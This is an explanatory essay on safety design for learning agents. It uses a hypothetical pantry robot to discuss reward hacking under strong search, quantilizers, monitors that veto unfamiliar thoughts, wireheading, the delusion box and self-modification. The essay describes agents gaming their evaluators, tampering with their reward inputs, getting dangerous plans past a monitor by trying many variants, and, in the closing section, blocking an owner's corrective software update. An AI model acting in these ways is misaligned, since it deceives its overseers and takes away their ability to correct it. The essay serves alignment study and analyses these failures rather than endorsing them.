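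Labels on other people's conduct can teach the robot the wrong preference. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. The designer wants the robot to dislike telling lies itself. The robot may instead learn to dislike all lying from videos of shopkeepers lying to customers. A robot with the intended preference stays honest, but one that dislikes all lying has a reason to stop people from lying, perhaps by controlling what they say. It might even lie to them to prevent more lies.

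Byrnes doesn't have a reliable solution. A designer might find where the world-model represents the agent itself and use that to turn a judgment about others into a preference about the agent's own actions. People seem to make a similar conversion when they see all their friends wearing something and want to wear it too. Otherwise, the designer has to label the agent's own actions, which means letting it take some bad ones. Those labels also depend on somebody noticing what the agent did, so it can again learn "don't get caught lying" instead of "don't lie".

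For early systems, Byrnes prefers an agent that considers its own wrongdoing much worse than harm it had no part in. Such an agent would tend to do nothing when in doubt, which is usually safer than trying to fix the world. Some people would instead prefer an AI that cares only about results, since concern with one's own part in events also leads to jockeying for credit and avoiding blame.

### Freezing the evaluator or letting it learn

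After training the Assessors, the designer must decide whether to let them keep learning. Freezing them protects what they learned from the labels, but the world-model they read keeps changing.

Suppose the world-model describes the contents of a shelf with two numbers, $h$. Full packets give $h = (1, 0)$ and empty packaging gives $h = (0, 1)$. The evaluator multiplies these numbers by its weights $w = (10, 0)$ and adds the results:

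$$s = w \cdot h$$

Full packets score 10 and empty packaging scores 0. As the world-model learns, it may come to use the two numbers the other way round. The layers that use $h$ can change to match, so its predictions needn't get worse, and prediction error doesn't prevent the swap. But the frozen evaluator would then give 10 to empty packaging and 0 to food. Real changes would usually be more gradual and partial. The household can change too. If someone develops coeliac disease, a frozen evaluator will keep favouring wheat flour that nobody should buy for them.

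Letting the evaluator learn continuously from reward solves the problem of changing representations. But Byrnes warns in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this tends to fit an agent's motives too closely to the reward function, including its mistakes.

For example, the robot's original camera-based reward counts a shelf of empty boxes as full. Suppose the evaluator learned from the household's labels to give 4 to leaving empty boxes on the shelves and 8 to going to the shop. The household then happens to leave empty boxes on every shelf, and the robot earns 10 points each evening. If the evaluator corrects a tenth of its error each time, the score for leaving the boxes there after $n$ evenings is

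$$10 - 6 \times 0.9^n$$

After 11 evenings this is 8.1, and the robot prefers keeping the boxes to going shopping. The learning rule has worked correctly, making the evaluator predict a bad reward more accurately.

Byrnes thinks stopping all learning on a fixed date is too crude, and he would consider pausing it in certain situations instead. Human compassion may work in a similar way. In his account, the brain's detector for other people learns when its innate circuits sense that someone is present. When nobody is there, it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. Most people therefore don't gradually learn that it's fine to mistreat friends who are away.

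The robot's evaluator could learn only on Sundays, when a householder opens the boxes and gives the true score, $y$. Its weights would change by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, m\,(y - w \cdot h)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ is 1 on Sundays and 0 on other days. The evaluator then learns nothing from the points that the camera awards for empty boxes. But it also recovers slowly when the world-model changes. Suppose the two numbers in $h$ swap, the step size is a tenth, and the householder gives one full shelf a score of 10 each Sunday. The score for full packets starts at 0 and takes seven weeks to pass 5. More frequent lessons would speed this up, but any mistakes the householder regularly makes would also affect the evaluator sooner.

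Byrnes says he has no elegant solution. One reader noted that an agent can have both problems at once, so a moderate amount of learning won't necessarily avoid either. In the pantry example, the evaluator could overvalue empty boxes and also misread the household's new diet. Automatically detecting unfamiliar plans could show the designer when to ask for new labels, but not what those labels should be.

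The household can at least check for each problem separately by keeping 50 labelled photographs that the evaluator never trains on and having the robot score them every month. If the scores change while the evaluator is frozen, the world-model has changed. If the evaluator is still learning and its scores rise mainly for photographs of empty boxes, it is probably fitting the camera's mistakes.

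## Limiting how hard the agent searches for high scores

The evaluator will make some mistakes whether the designer freezes it or lets it keep learning. The harm these mistakes do depends partly on how many plans the agent compares. A plan can get the highest score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

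Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value will overestimate the chosen option by that amount on average.

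The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler calculated it as 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart (they had first calculated 0.22) and 0.07 when they are three units apart. An agent that compares many similar plans is therefore especially prone to this disappointment.

For a larger search, let each plan's score be its worth plus an independent error, and let both follow a standard normal distribution, so that an average plan is worth 0. The best of 100 plans then scores about 3.5 on average but is worth only about 1.8. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected worth $V$ of a plan with score $s$, when the average plan is worth $\mu$ and the errors $X$ average zero:

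$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,(s-\mu)$$

With equal variances, the fraction is a half, so half of the winner's lead is real. A longer search still helps in this case, but by less than the increase in scores.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, and this formula is a simple way to do so. If every plan has the same error variance, the correction only lowers the robot's expectations, and the robot still picks the same plan. If some scores are less reliable than others, the correction can change which plan it picks. Suppose plans for the pantry have an average worth of 5 with a variance of 4, and the error variance is 1 for the familiar shop but 4 for the new wholesaler. The shop's score of 8 shrinks to $5 + 0.8 \times 3 = 7.4$, and the wholesaler's 9 shrinks to $5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$, so the robot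 goes to the shop.

However, the correction needs accurate variances. A robot that has only dealt with punctual suppliers may give the wholesaler an error variance of 1 as well. The corrected score is then 8.2, and the robot chooses the wholesaler. A search over many plans will also tend to find the ones whose unreliability the robot has underestimated.

### When a longer search makes the choice worse

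Suppose a different evaluator scores 999 of every 1,000 plans exactly right but gives the remaining one a huge bonus unrelated to its worth. The bonuses vary so much in size that the plan with the largest bonus always scores highest.

| Plans compared | Winner's average worth, normal errors | Winner's average worth, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
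| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When the agent searches 10,000 plans, at least one almost always gets a bonus, and the agent does about as well as it would by picking a plan at random. But this evaluator does better than the other in short searches, so a designer who tested both on a few dozen plans would probably prefer it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are not all that rare. More exactly, the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

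$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Whether more search helps depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. Suppose the errors are independent of worth, and the agent accepts only plans that score above some threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than worth does, the expected worth of the accepted plans falls back to the average as the threshold rises. But if the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors, and worth has no upper limit, then expected worth rises without limit.

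Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to find out which kind of errors real evaluators make. Reward models are networks that learn to score text from people's choices. One model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 passages written by a language model. Its scores on random strings were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only small gains. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

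Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the errors depend on a plan's worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is exact for very good and very bad plans but erratic for ordinary ones, whose worth is between −1 and 1. If its errors on ordinary plans have a standard deviation of 2, an extremely high score almost always belongs to an ordinary plan that the evaluator has overrated by chance. The robot ends up with plans worth no more than about 1, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between error and worth explains why language models get worse under heavy optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

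### Search in games and translation

MuZero, the game-playing agent that learns its own world-model, doesn't search freely. At each point in its tree of simulated moves, it tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's estimated value, $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the learned policy gives it, $N$ is the number of simulations run from that point, $N(a)$ is how many of them tried this move, and $c$ is about 1.25. After 100 simulations, an untried move gets a bonus of 6.3 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.13 if the probability is 0.01. The search therefore rarely tries moves that the policy gives a low probability.

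In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that this restriction matters a great deal. They trained 80 agents on three games (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and Atari's Breakout). For every possible short sequence of moves, they compared the rewards the agent's world-model predicted with those the game would really give. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its predictions for that sequence were.

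They then gave every move the same prior probability, so that the search could go anywhere, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. This free search failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. With the pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search using the game's true rules. When the policy guided the search again, planning beat the policy alone in two of the games, but not in Breakout. The improvement was small compared with what a search using the true rules could achieve. So the policy kept the search where the model's predictions were accurate, but this also left less room to find better moves.

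Machine translation researchers have seen what happens when a search finds the highest score. A translation network scores a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Systems usually look for a high score with beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that always finds the highest-scoring translation and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

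For 51.8% of the sentences, the best-scoring translation contained no words. The best-scoring translations had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, of 2.1, compared with 30.3 for beam search with a beam of ten. Beam search worked well partly because it missed the best-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

The empty translation wins because every extra word multiplies the score by a number below one. If a good 20-word translation has an average probability of a half per word, its score is about one in a million. A network that assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to stopping immediately will score the empty translation ten times higher. This error is systematic and grows with sentence length. For sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words), the empty translation almost always won.

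Simple fixes didn't remove the bias. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many of the highest-scoring translations were only slightly longer than that. Dividing each score by the translation's length corrected the lengths, but exact search then reached a BLEU score of 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search reached without the correction. Widening a beam search also eventually lowers quality. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that quality peaked at a beam of ten and that wider beams produced translations that were too short.

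### How the score and the worth part company in language models

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models in 2022. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers and used these smaller models as the evaluators. They then either chose the best of $n$ answers according to a small model or used its scores to train the generator by reinforcement learning. They treated the large model's scores as the true worth of the results.

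They measured how far each method had moved from the original generator $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which is zero if the new policy $\pi$ gives every answer its old probability. For the best of $n$ answers it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true reward followed

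$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both formulas the true reward rises and then falls. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The best of 100 answers has a true reward of 1.18, the best of about 1,400 reaches the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 has 1.16. The curve is quite flat near its peak, so an agent that searches somewhat too little loses very little true reward.

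Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger evaluators remained more reliable under optimisation. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the search, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers warned that the formulas might fail for a model that could deliberately manipulate its evaluator, which their models could not do.

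The problem remains even without a separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them too.

More recent work has looked closely at choosing the best of many samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had language models answer school mathematics problems and let a reward model pick from $N$ answers. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as $N$ grew, while the winning scores kept rising. They also proved a limit that applies to every method of choosing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the evaluator's typical (root-mean-square) error on the generator's ordinary output, and let $C$ measure how rarely the generator proposes the good answers. For any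 method there is some case in which it falls short of the good answers by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the pantry example, if the robot's generator proposes the ideal plan once in 100 tries, $C$ is 100, and with a typical error of 0.1 points the shortfall is 0.25 points. If it proposes that plan once in 10,000 tries, the shortfall is 2.5 points. A typical error of 0.1 can include a large mistake, since an evaluator that is off by 10 points on one plan in 10,000 and right about all the others has exactly that typical error.

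Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true reward can change as the search gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They look for the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs examples with both the evaluator's scores and the true rewards.

They also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point, but it seems to need a further condition. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if its score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The best of three plans is then worth 0.61 on average, the best of 30 is worth 0.07, and the best of 5,000 is worth 0.99, so the curve has two turning points. The curve has a single peak if a plan's worth rises and then falls as its score increases. This may often be true,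 but a designer can't assume it.

How long a search the evaluator can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain over the original generator is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true worth, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons the evaluator learned from, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, searching harder can't raise this limit. For best-of-$n$, this means that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

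Under this formula, the gain grows very slowly with more data. If $p$ is near 1, doubling the gain that 600 comparisons allow would take around $600^4$, or 130 billion, comparisons. The experiments also showed slow growth. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The evaluators learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to new requests. The peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when noise had changed a third of the labels. But $\log M$ fitted the smallest evaluator's results almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

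### Keeping close to familiar plans

Some researchers conclude that an agent shouldn't search against an evaluator at all. A designer who keeps the search can limit how much more likely the search makes any plan than it would be under the generator alone. Developers of language models often do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the model being trained and the original model.

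Gao and colleagues found that this penalty didn't improve the true reward for a given divergence. It had about the same effect as ending training early, although they thought the result might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence by making extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common.

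Suppose one in a million of the plans proposed by the pantry robot's generator is to rewrite the scoring software. The table compares a policy that rewrites the software one time in 100 with a policy that picks the better of two ordinary plans.

| Change in policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest increase in any plan's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two plans | 0.19 | 0.33 | 2 times |
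| Rewrite the software one time in 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 times |

The KL penalty is smaller for the dangerous change. If rewriting the software scored 1,000 points, that change would also raise the average score by about 10. Kwa and colleagues did not find such a large gain for so small a penalty in the reward model they attacked. Using their highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

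The chi-squared divergence averages the increase in probability rather than its logarithm, so it penalises large increases much more heavily. Huang and colleagues use it in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. In effect, a plan's chance of selection grows only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, so a single high score can't dominate the selection. They prove that drawing more samples doesn't make this method worse, and in the mathematics test its accuracy held steady while best-of-$N$'s fell. The designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the guarantee depends on the scores having a low average error on the generator's usual output.

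A quantilizer directly limits how much more likely any plan can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as an alternative to agents that maximise. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a person might try, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by score. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of following the base distribution. With $q$ at 1%, the robot would rewrite its software at most once in 10,000 decisions.

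Picking the best of 100 plans has the same limit, but the quantilizer's choice is worth slightly more on average. With the normal errors from earlier, it is worth about 1.9, against 1.8 for the best of 100. With the rare huge errors, the figures are 2.4 and 2.3. More importantly, a designer can keep $q$ fixed and let the robot consider a million plans without increasing the risk. If the robot instead picked the best of a million plans, those plans would include the rewriting plan 63% of the time.

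All of this depends on a safe base distribution. If training has already taught the generator to propose plans that the evaluator overrates, the quantilizer will start from those plans. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm each evening becomes about 3.6% over a year, and a robot that separately picks from the top half at each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence up to $2^{10} = 1,024$ times as likely. The limit on how much more likely a plan can become also applies to excellent plans that the generator rarely proposes, so there may be no fraction that is both small enough for useful plans and large enough for safety.

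### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A designer can also lower the scores of plans whose results the agent can't predict well. Yu, Thomas and colleagues did this in MOPO (2020), a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't correct their mistakes by trying things out. It replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

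where $u$ estimates the world-model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm that the error could do, the adjusted total never exceeds the real one on average. A plan that still looks good after the deduction then really is at least that good.

In practice the agent has to estimate $u$, usually from several networks trained on the same data. Suppose five versions of the robot's value function score the shop between 7.8 and 8.2, and the wholesaler between 7 and 11. If the designer subtracts half of each range from its midpoint, the shop gets 7.8 and the wholesaler 7. But all five versions learned from the same punctual suppliers, so they may well share the mistake and all score the wholesaler at about 9. The penalty would then be close to zero, and the robot would choose the wholesaler. Eisenstein and others state in the title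 of a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Fresh labels deal with shared errors more directly. Checking the plans that the search now favours and retraining the evaluator on the results reduces its mistakes about those plans. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of training, with a new evaluator for each, should raise the final true reward by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for very large $k$. Retraining also doesn't reduce the ordinary overrating caused by random noise.

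### Several assessors, each with a limit

The search is also safer if, as Byrnes suggests, each scale has a minimum score and diminishing returns above it. But even if three assessors make independent errors and each misses only one bad plan in 100, a robot that considers a million bad plans will probably find one that passes all three.

Diminishing returns also shrink enormous errors. If each scale can contribute at most 10 points, no bonus can be worth 1,000. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the true value of outcomes can be heavy-tailed too. An agent that trades shares for a capped reward has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A cap at 10 also creates ties in the pantry example. A plan that fills every shelf and a plan that only fools the camera might both reach the cap, leaving the evaluator no way to choose between them.

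The robot could instead take the first plan that passes every minimum. This shortens the search, and the designer can estimate its length from how often plans pass. Raising the minimums doesn't necessarily make the accepted plans better, and it can make them riskier. When errors are heavy-tailed, a plan that passes very high minimums is more likely to be greatly overrated than to be excellent.

### Vetoing unfamiliar thoughts

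Byrnes proposes a monitor that looks for signs of edge cases, his term for situations where the agent's concepts are breaking down. One sign is that an assessor gives a wide range of possible values where it normally gives a narrow one. Another is that assessors whose outputs usually agree give different results. The errors in predicted reward could also flip between positive and negative as the agent attends to different aspects of the same plan, or the world-model could settle on an interpretation to which it assigns a very low probability. When the monitor detects an edge case, it could make the thought's valence negative, and the thought would disappear.

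This differs from an uncertainty penalty because no score is high enough to overcome it once the monitor recognises a plan as strange. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting edge cases, but much less sure what the agent should do after detecting one.

An agent that vetoes everything unfamiliar may end up doing nothing. Suppose a shopping trip takes 20 thoughts, and the monitor wrongly vetoes 5% of ordinary thoughts. If these mistakes are independent, the robot completes only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of its trips without interruption. If the usual shop closes down, every remaining plan is unfamiliar, so the monitor vetoes them all and the robot stops shopping. It can't learn that a new shop is reliable because it never goes there.

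Byrnes would probably consider this failure acceptable for a pantry robot. He notes that a paralysed AI is dangerous only if somebody has put it in charge of something like a burning aeroplane. The greater danger is that developers would probably make the monitor less sensitive until the agent got some work done, and nobody could be sure that the remaining caution was enough. Lowering the false veto rate to 1% would let the robot complete 82% of its trips, but the monitor would also miss more of the plans it was meant to stop.

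A generator can also get a dangerous plan past a sensitive monitor by trying many versions of it. If the monitor catches 99% of dangerous plans and the generator tries 100 versions of one, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets through (again assuming independent mistakes). The designer therefore has to limit the number of attempts, or treat a run of vetoes on similar plans as a warning sign.

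Byrnes considers two ways for the agent to overcome paralysis by learning. The monitor could shut the agent down and show its internal activity to the programmers, who would score the thought themselves. They would need better tools than they have now to understand what the agent was thinking about. Alternatively, the agent could want to ask for clarification, as a helpful person does. It could then use all its abilities to explain the problem. But its wish to ask would be another learned motive that might fail in strange circumstances, and no separate mechanism would catch the failure. For example, the agent might have to decide whether a leading question counts as asking for clarification.

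The pantry robot could get some of the same benefit from small trials. It could order one bag of flour from the wholesaler and keep buying everything else from the shop. A late delivery would do the household little harm and would give the value function its first example of an unpunctual supplier. This works only for plans that can be tried on a small scale and reversed, which rules out rewriting the scoring software.

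### When to search less

A household can find a suitable length of search by trying several. The robot could compare 10 plans every evening for a few weeks, then 100, then 1,000, while a person counts the stocked shelves. The designer would plot the average score of the chosen plans alongside the count.

A growing gap between the two isn't itself a reason to stop searching. With normally distributed errors, the gap grows from about 1.8 at 100 plans to 2.7 at 10,000, but the longer search still finds better plans. Good results over a short period aren't conclusive. With the rare huge errors in the earlier table, a robot that compares ten plans picks a wildly overrated one on about 1% of evenings, so it has a 74% chance of going a month without picking one.

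The search is clearly failing when the score rises while the independent measure falls. Suppose the robot's average score goes from 8 to 9.5 as it compares more plans, but the number of stocked shelves drops from eight to six. The extra search is then finding plans that the evaluator overrates, and the robot should go back to comparing fewer.

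## Handling plans that would change the evaluator

A shorter search makes the pantry robot less likely to think of rewriting its scoring software, but the plan still scores ten if it comes up. A brain can approve such a plan too, as in Byrnes's example of someone who thinks of surgically altering their own Steering Subsystem. Byrnes notes in *Reward Is Not Enough* that the hypothalamus and brainstem seem to do almost no learning. This makes sense, because circuits that learned to maximise a signal they calculate themselves would soon produce a high signal all the time. The lack of learning keeps the learning process from changing the innate rules, but surgery could still change them.

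### Why an agent might not want reward

Wireheading means pursuing the reward signal itself. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that not every agent that learns from reward will do this as soon as it can. The learning rule, which he calls a "little demon", edits the agent's desires crudely. If the agent expected 10 points from something and got −5, the rule makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The agent then pursues its desires, which may or may not include reward.

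Whether such plans score well depends partly on what the agent learned first. Suppose a successful shopping trip earns a robot 8 points and also raises a number in its memory, the reward reading. If the robot already wants full shelves when it discovers the reading, the reward no longer surprises it, so it doesn't learn to want the reading as well. If it noticed both from the start and the learning rule gave them equal credit, it would value each at 4 points. A plan to raise the reading without buying food would then score 4, which is less than shopping scores, but the robot could choose that plan on a day when the shop is shut.

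Byrnes calls this a weak wireheading drive, because the agent wants other things besides more reward. He expects this to be more likely than a strong drive, in which the agent wants only reward. The agent is also less likely to come to desire the reading because credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before a surprise, and the reading arrives with the reward. A designer who could find the reading in the world-model might also fix its desirability at zero.

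One accident could undo this protection. If the robot happens to alter its software while the shelves are empty and receives 100 points when it expected none, a learning rule that corrects a tenth of each error raises the value the robot assigns to altering the software from 0 to 10, above the 8 it assigns to shopping. So the designer can't rely on the order of learning alone, and has to consider how the agent scores such plans before it has tried any of them.

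### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an agent that can change its own inputs. The agent is based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and that no real computer could run. It has a "delusion box", which replaces observations from the world with any others the agent chooses. A photograph of full shelves taped over the camera lens would serve as a delusion box for the pantry robot.

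Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument for an agent that maximises reward. Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. With the box it can get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use it is worth at least $P$. Without the box it gets an average of $r$, which is less than 1. Even if the agent would get the maximum in every world that has no box, leaving the box alone is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The box is therefore certain to win when

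$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8, the agent uses the box once it is more than 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about an agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations, and about one that tries to predict its next observation, since the box can make observations very predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't consistently choose the box, because it would see only what it had put there. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. They still show that understanding the world more accurately can make the problem worse, because the agent needs to know about the box to use it.

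### Scoring what happened instead of what the camera shows

In 2011 Daniel Dewey described observation-utility agents, which apply their own utility function to their whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up rewards from outside. The history would include the robot taping the photograph, so the function could give that evening a zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because the function can reward that way of acting and nothing else. But a designer who knew exactly what the robot should do could program it to do that. A practical function would have to recognise a great many tricks from a record of motor commands and images.

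Hibbard's solution is to compute the score from the agent's learned world-model. He introduces it with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and his concern for them depends on that belief, not on what he can see. He can watch a film without being fooled, because it updates his ideas about a make-believe world and leaves his ideas about the dogs alone. In his formula, $h$ is the agent's history, $q$ is the world-model it has learned, and $z$ is a possible course of hidden events:

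$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

After the robot tapes the photograph to its lens, the camera shows ten full shelves. The robot's world-model accounts for the tape and assigns a 90% chance to four shelves being full and a 10% chance to five. The plan's score is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5 = 4.1$, so the robot prefers going to the shop, which scores 8.

To test the idea, Hibbard constructs a small world with three on-off variables that follow a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks the rule at random 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and earns a point whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations. Hibbard proves that the agent won't do this, because it would lose track of the hidden variable and its guesses would eventually be no better than chance. The proof covers only this example, not model-based agents in general,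 and it depends on the randomness, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model wouldn't need to keep observing.

Hibbard's design needs the agent to learn a world-model before its mature utility function can work. It also needs a reliable way to match a specification such as "John Smith is healthy" to something in that model. If the match is wrong, the agent can pursue the wrong thing even when its model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the worry about inaccurate models by arguing that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of gross errors, but an evaluator can also misinterpret an accurate belief, and a search for high scores would favour beliefs that score too high as a result.

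### Scoring the future with the present evaluator

A world-model doesn't help if the robot can replace the function that reads it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that communicates through a text interface. The designer expects the program to type chess moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command changing its utility function to "return 1". Every position then gets the maximum value.

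Whether the program would want to do this depends on which evaluator it uses to score the future. Let $u_t$ be the evaluator that will exist at time $t$, let $u_0$ be the present one, and let $s_t$ be the state of the world. The two candidates are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u_t(s_t)\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u_0(s_t)\Big]$$

Under the second, the present-evaluator rule, the agent scores future states with its current evaluator, not the one it will have then.

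For the pantry robot, restocking scores 8 under either formula. Suppose the robot could edit its evaluator to award 100 points every evening, and it looks far enough ahead for an unstocked pantry to be empty. The edited evaluator would give this future 100, but the present evaluator, which scores the food the world-model predicts, gives it 0. A robot that follows the rule therefore goes shopping, because it predicts that nobody would buy food after the edit, not because it has learned that editing is forbidden.

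Everitt and colleagues made the generous assumption that an agent can make any change to itself at any time. They proved that an agent that uses future evaluators can do no better than to set its utility to the maximum forever. If each step earns at most one point and the discount factor is 0.9, this plan earns 10 points, the most possible. They call this agent hedonistic and warn that it might afterwards care only about its own survival. They also proved that an agent that uses its present evaluator, and foresees how changes to itself would affect its later actions, makes only changes that are harmless by that evaluator's standards. Hibbard had already shown that at least one best plan for such an agent leaves its utility function alone. The 2016 theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every best plan, so even if several plans tie for best, none of them includes a harmful change.

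The idea is older than these proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber used it in 2007 for the Gödel machine, a proposed program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

The rule protects only what the present evaluator scores. If that evaluator simply repeats the reward reading, the robot can leave the evaluator intact and tamper with the reading. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about their chess program, which might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard software to always report a win. The rule therefore needs something like Hibbard's world-model, and even then it doesn't prevent the robot from choosing plans that the present evaluator overrates by mistake.

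### The same rule resists correction

Suppose the household is going away for several months and wants only three shelves stocked, so the owner sends new scoring software. The robot predicts that if it installs the software, it will stock three shelves from then on, which its present evaluator scores 3. If it switches off its wireless connection first, it will keep stocking eight, which scores 8. The same rule that led the robot to reject the self-serving edit now leads it to block the owner.

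Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that follows the rule will resist a correction to a badly specified utility function. If its designers intended it to learn their values gradually, it will want to stop learning to keep its current values. People feel similarly about some changes to their own values. Byrnes doesn't mind that his brain may one day make him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would object strongly if it were gradually making him stop loving his children.

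A designer can remove the resistance by making the robot ignore how a change would affect its later behaviour. The robot then plans as if it will keep using its current evaluator, even if its software changes. The table assumes that the corrected evaluator would give a score of 9 to a pantry with three stocked shelves, and that editing and blocking take no effort.

| Plan | Future evaluator | Present evaluator | Present evaluator, ignoring the change |
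|---|---|---|---|
| Restock as usual | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Edit the evaluator | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Accept the correction | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Block the correction | 8 | 8 | 8 |

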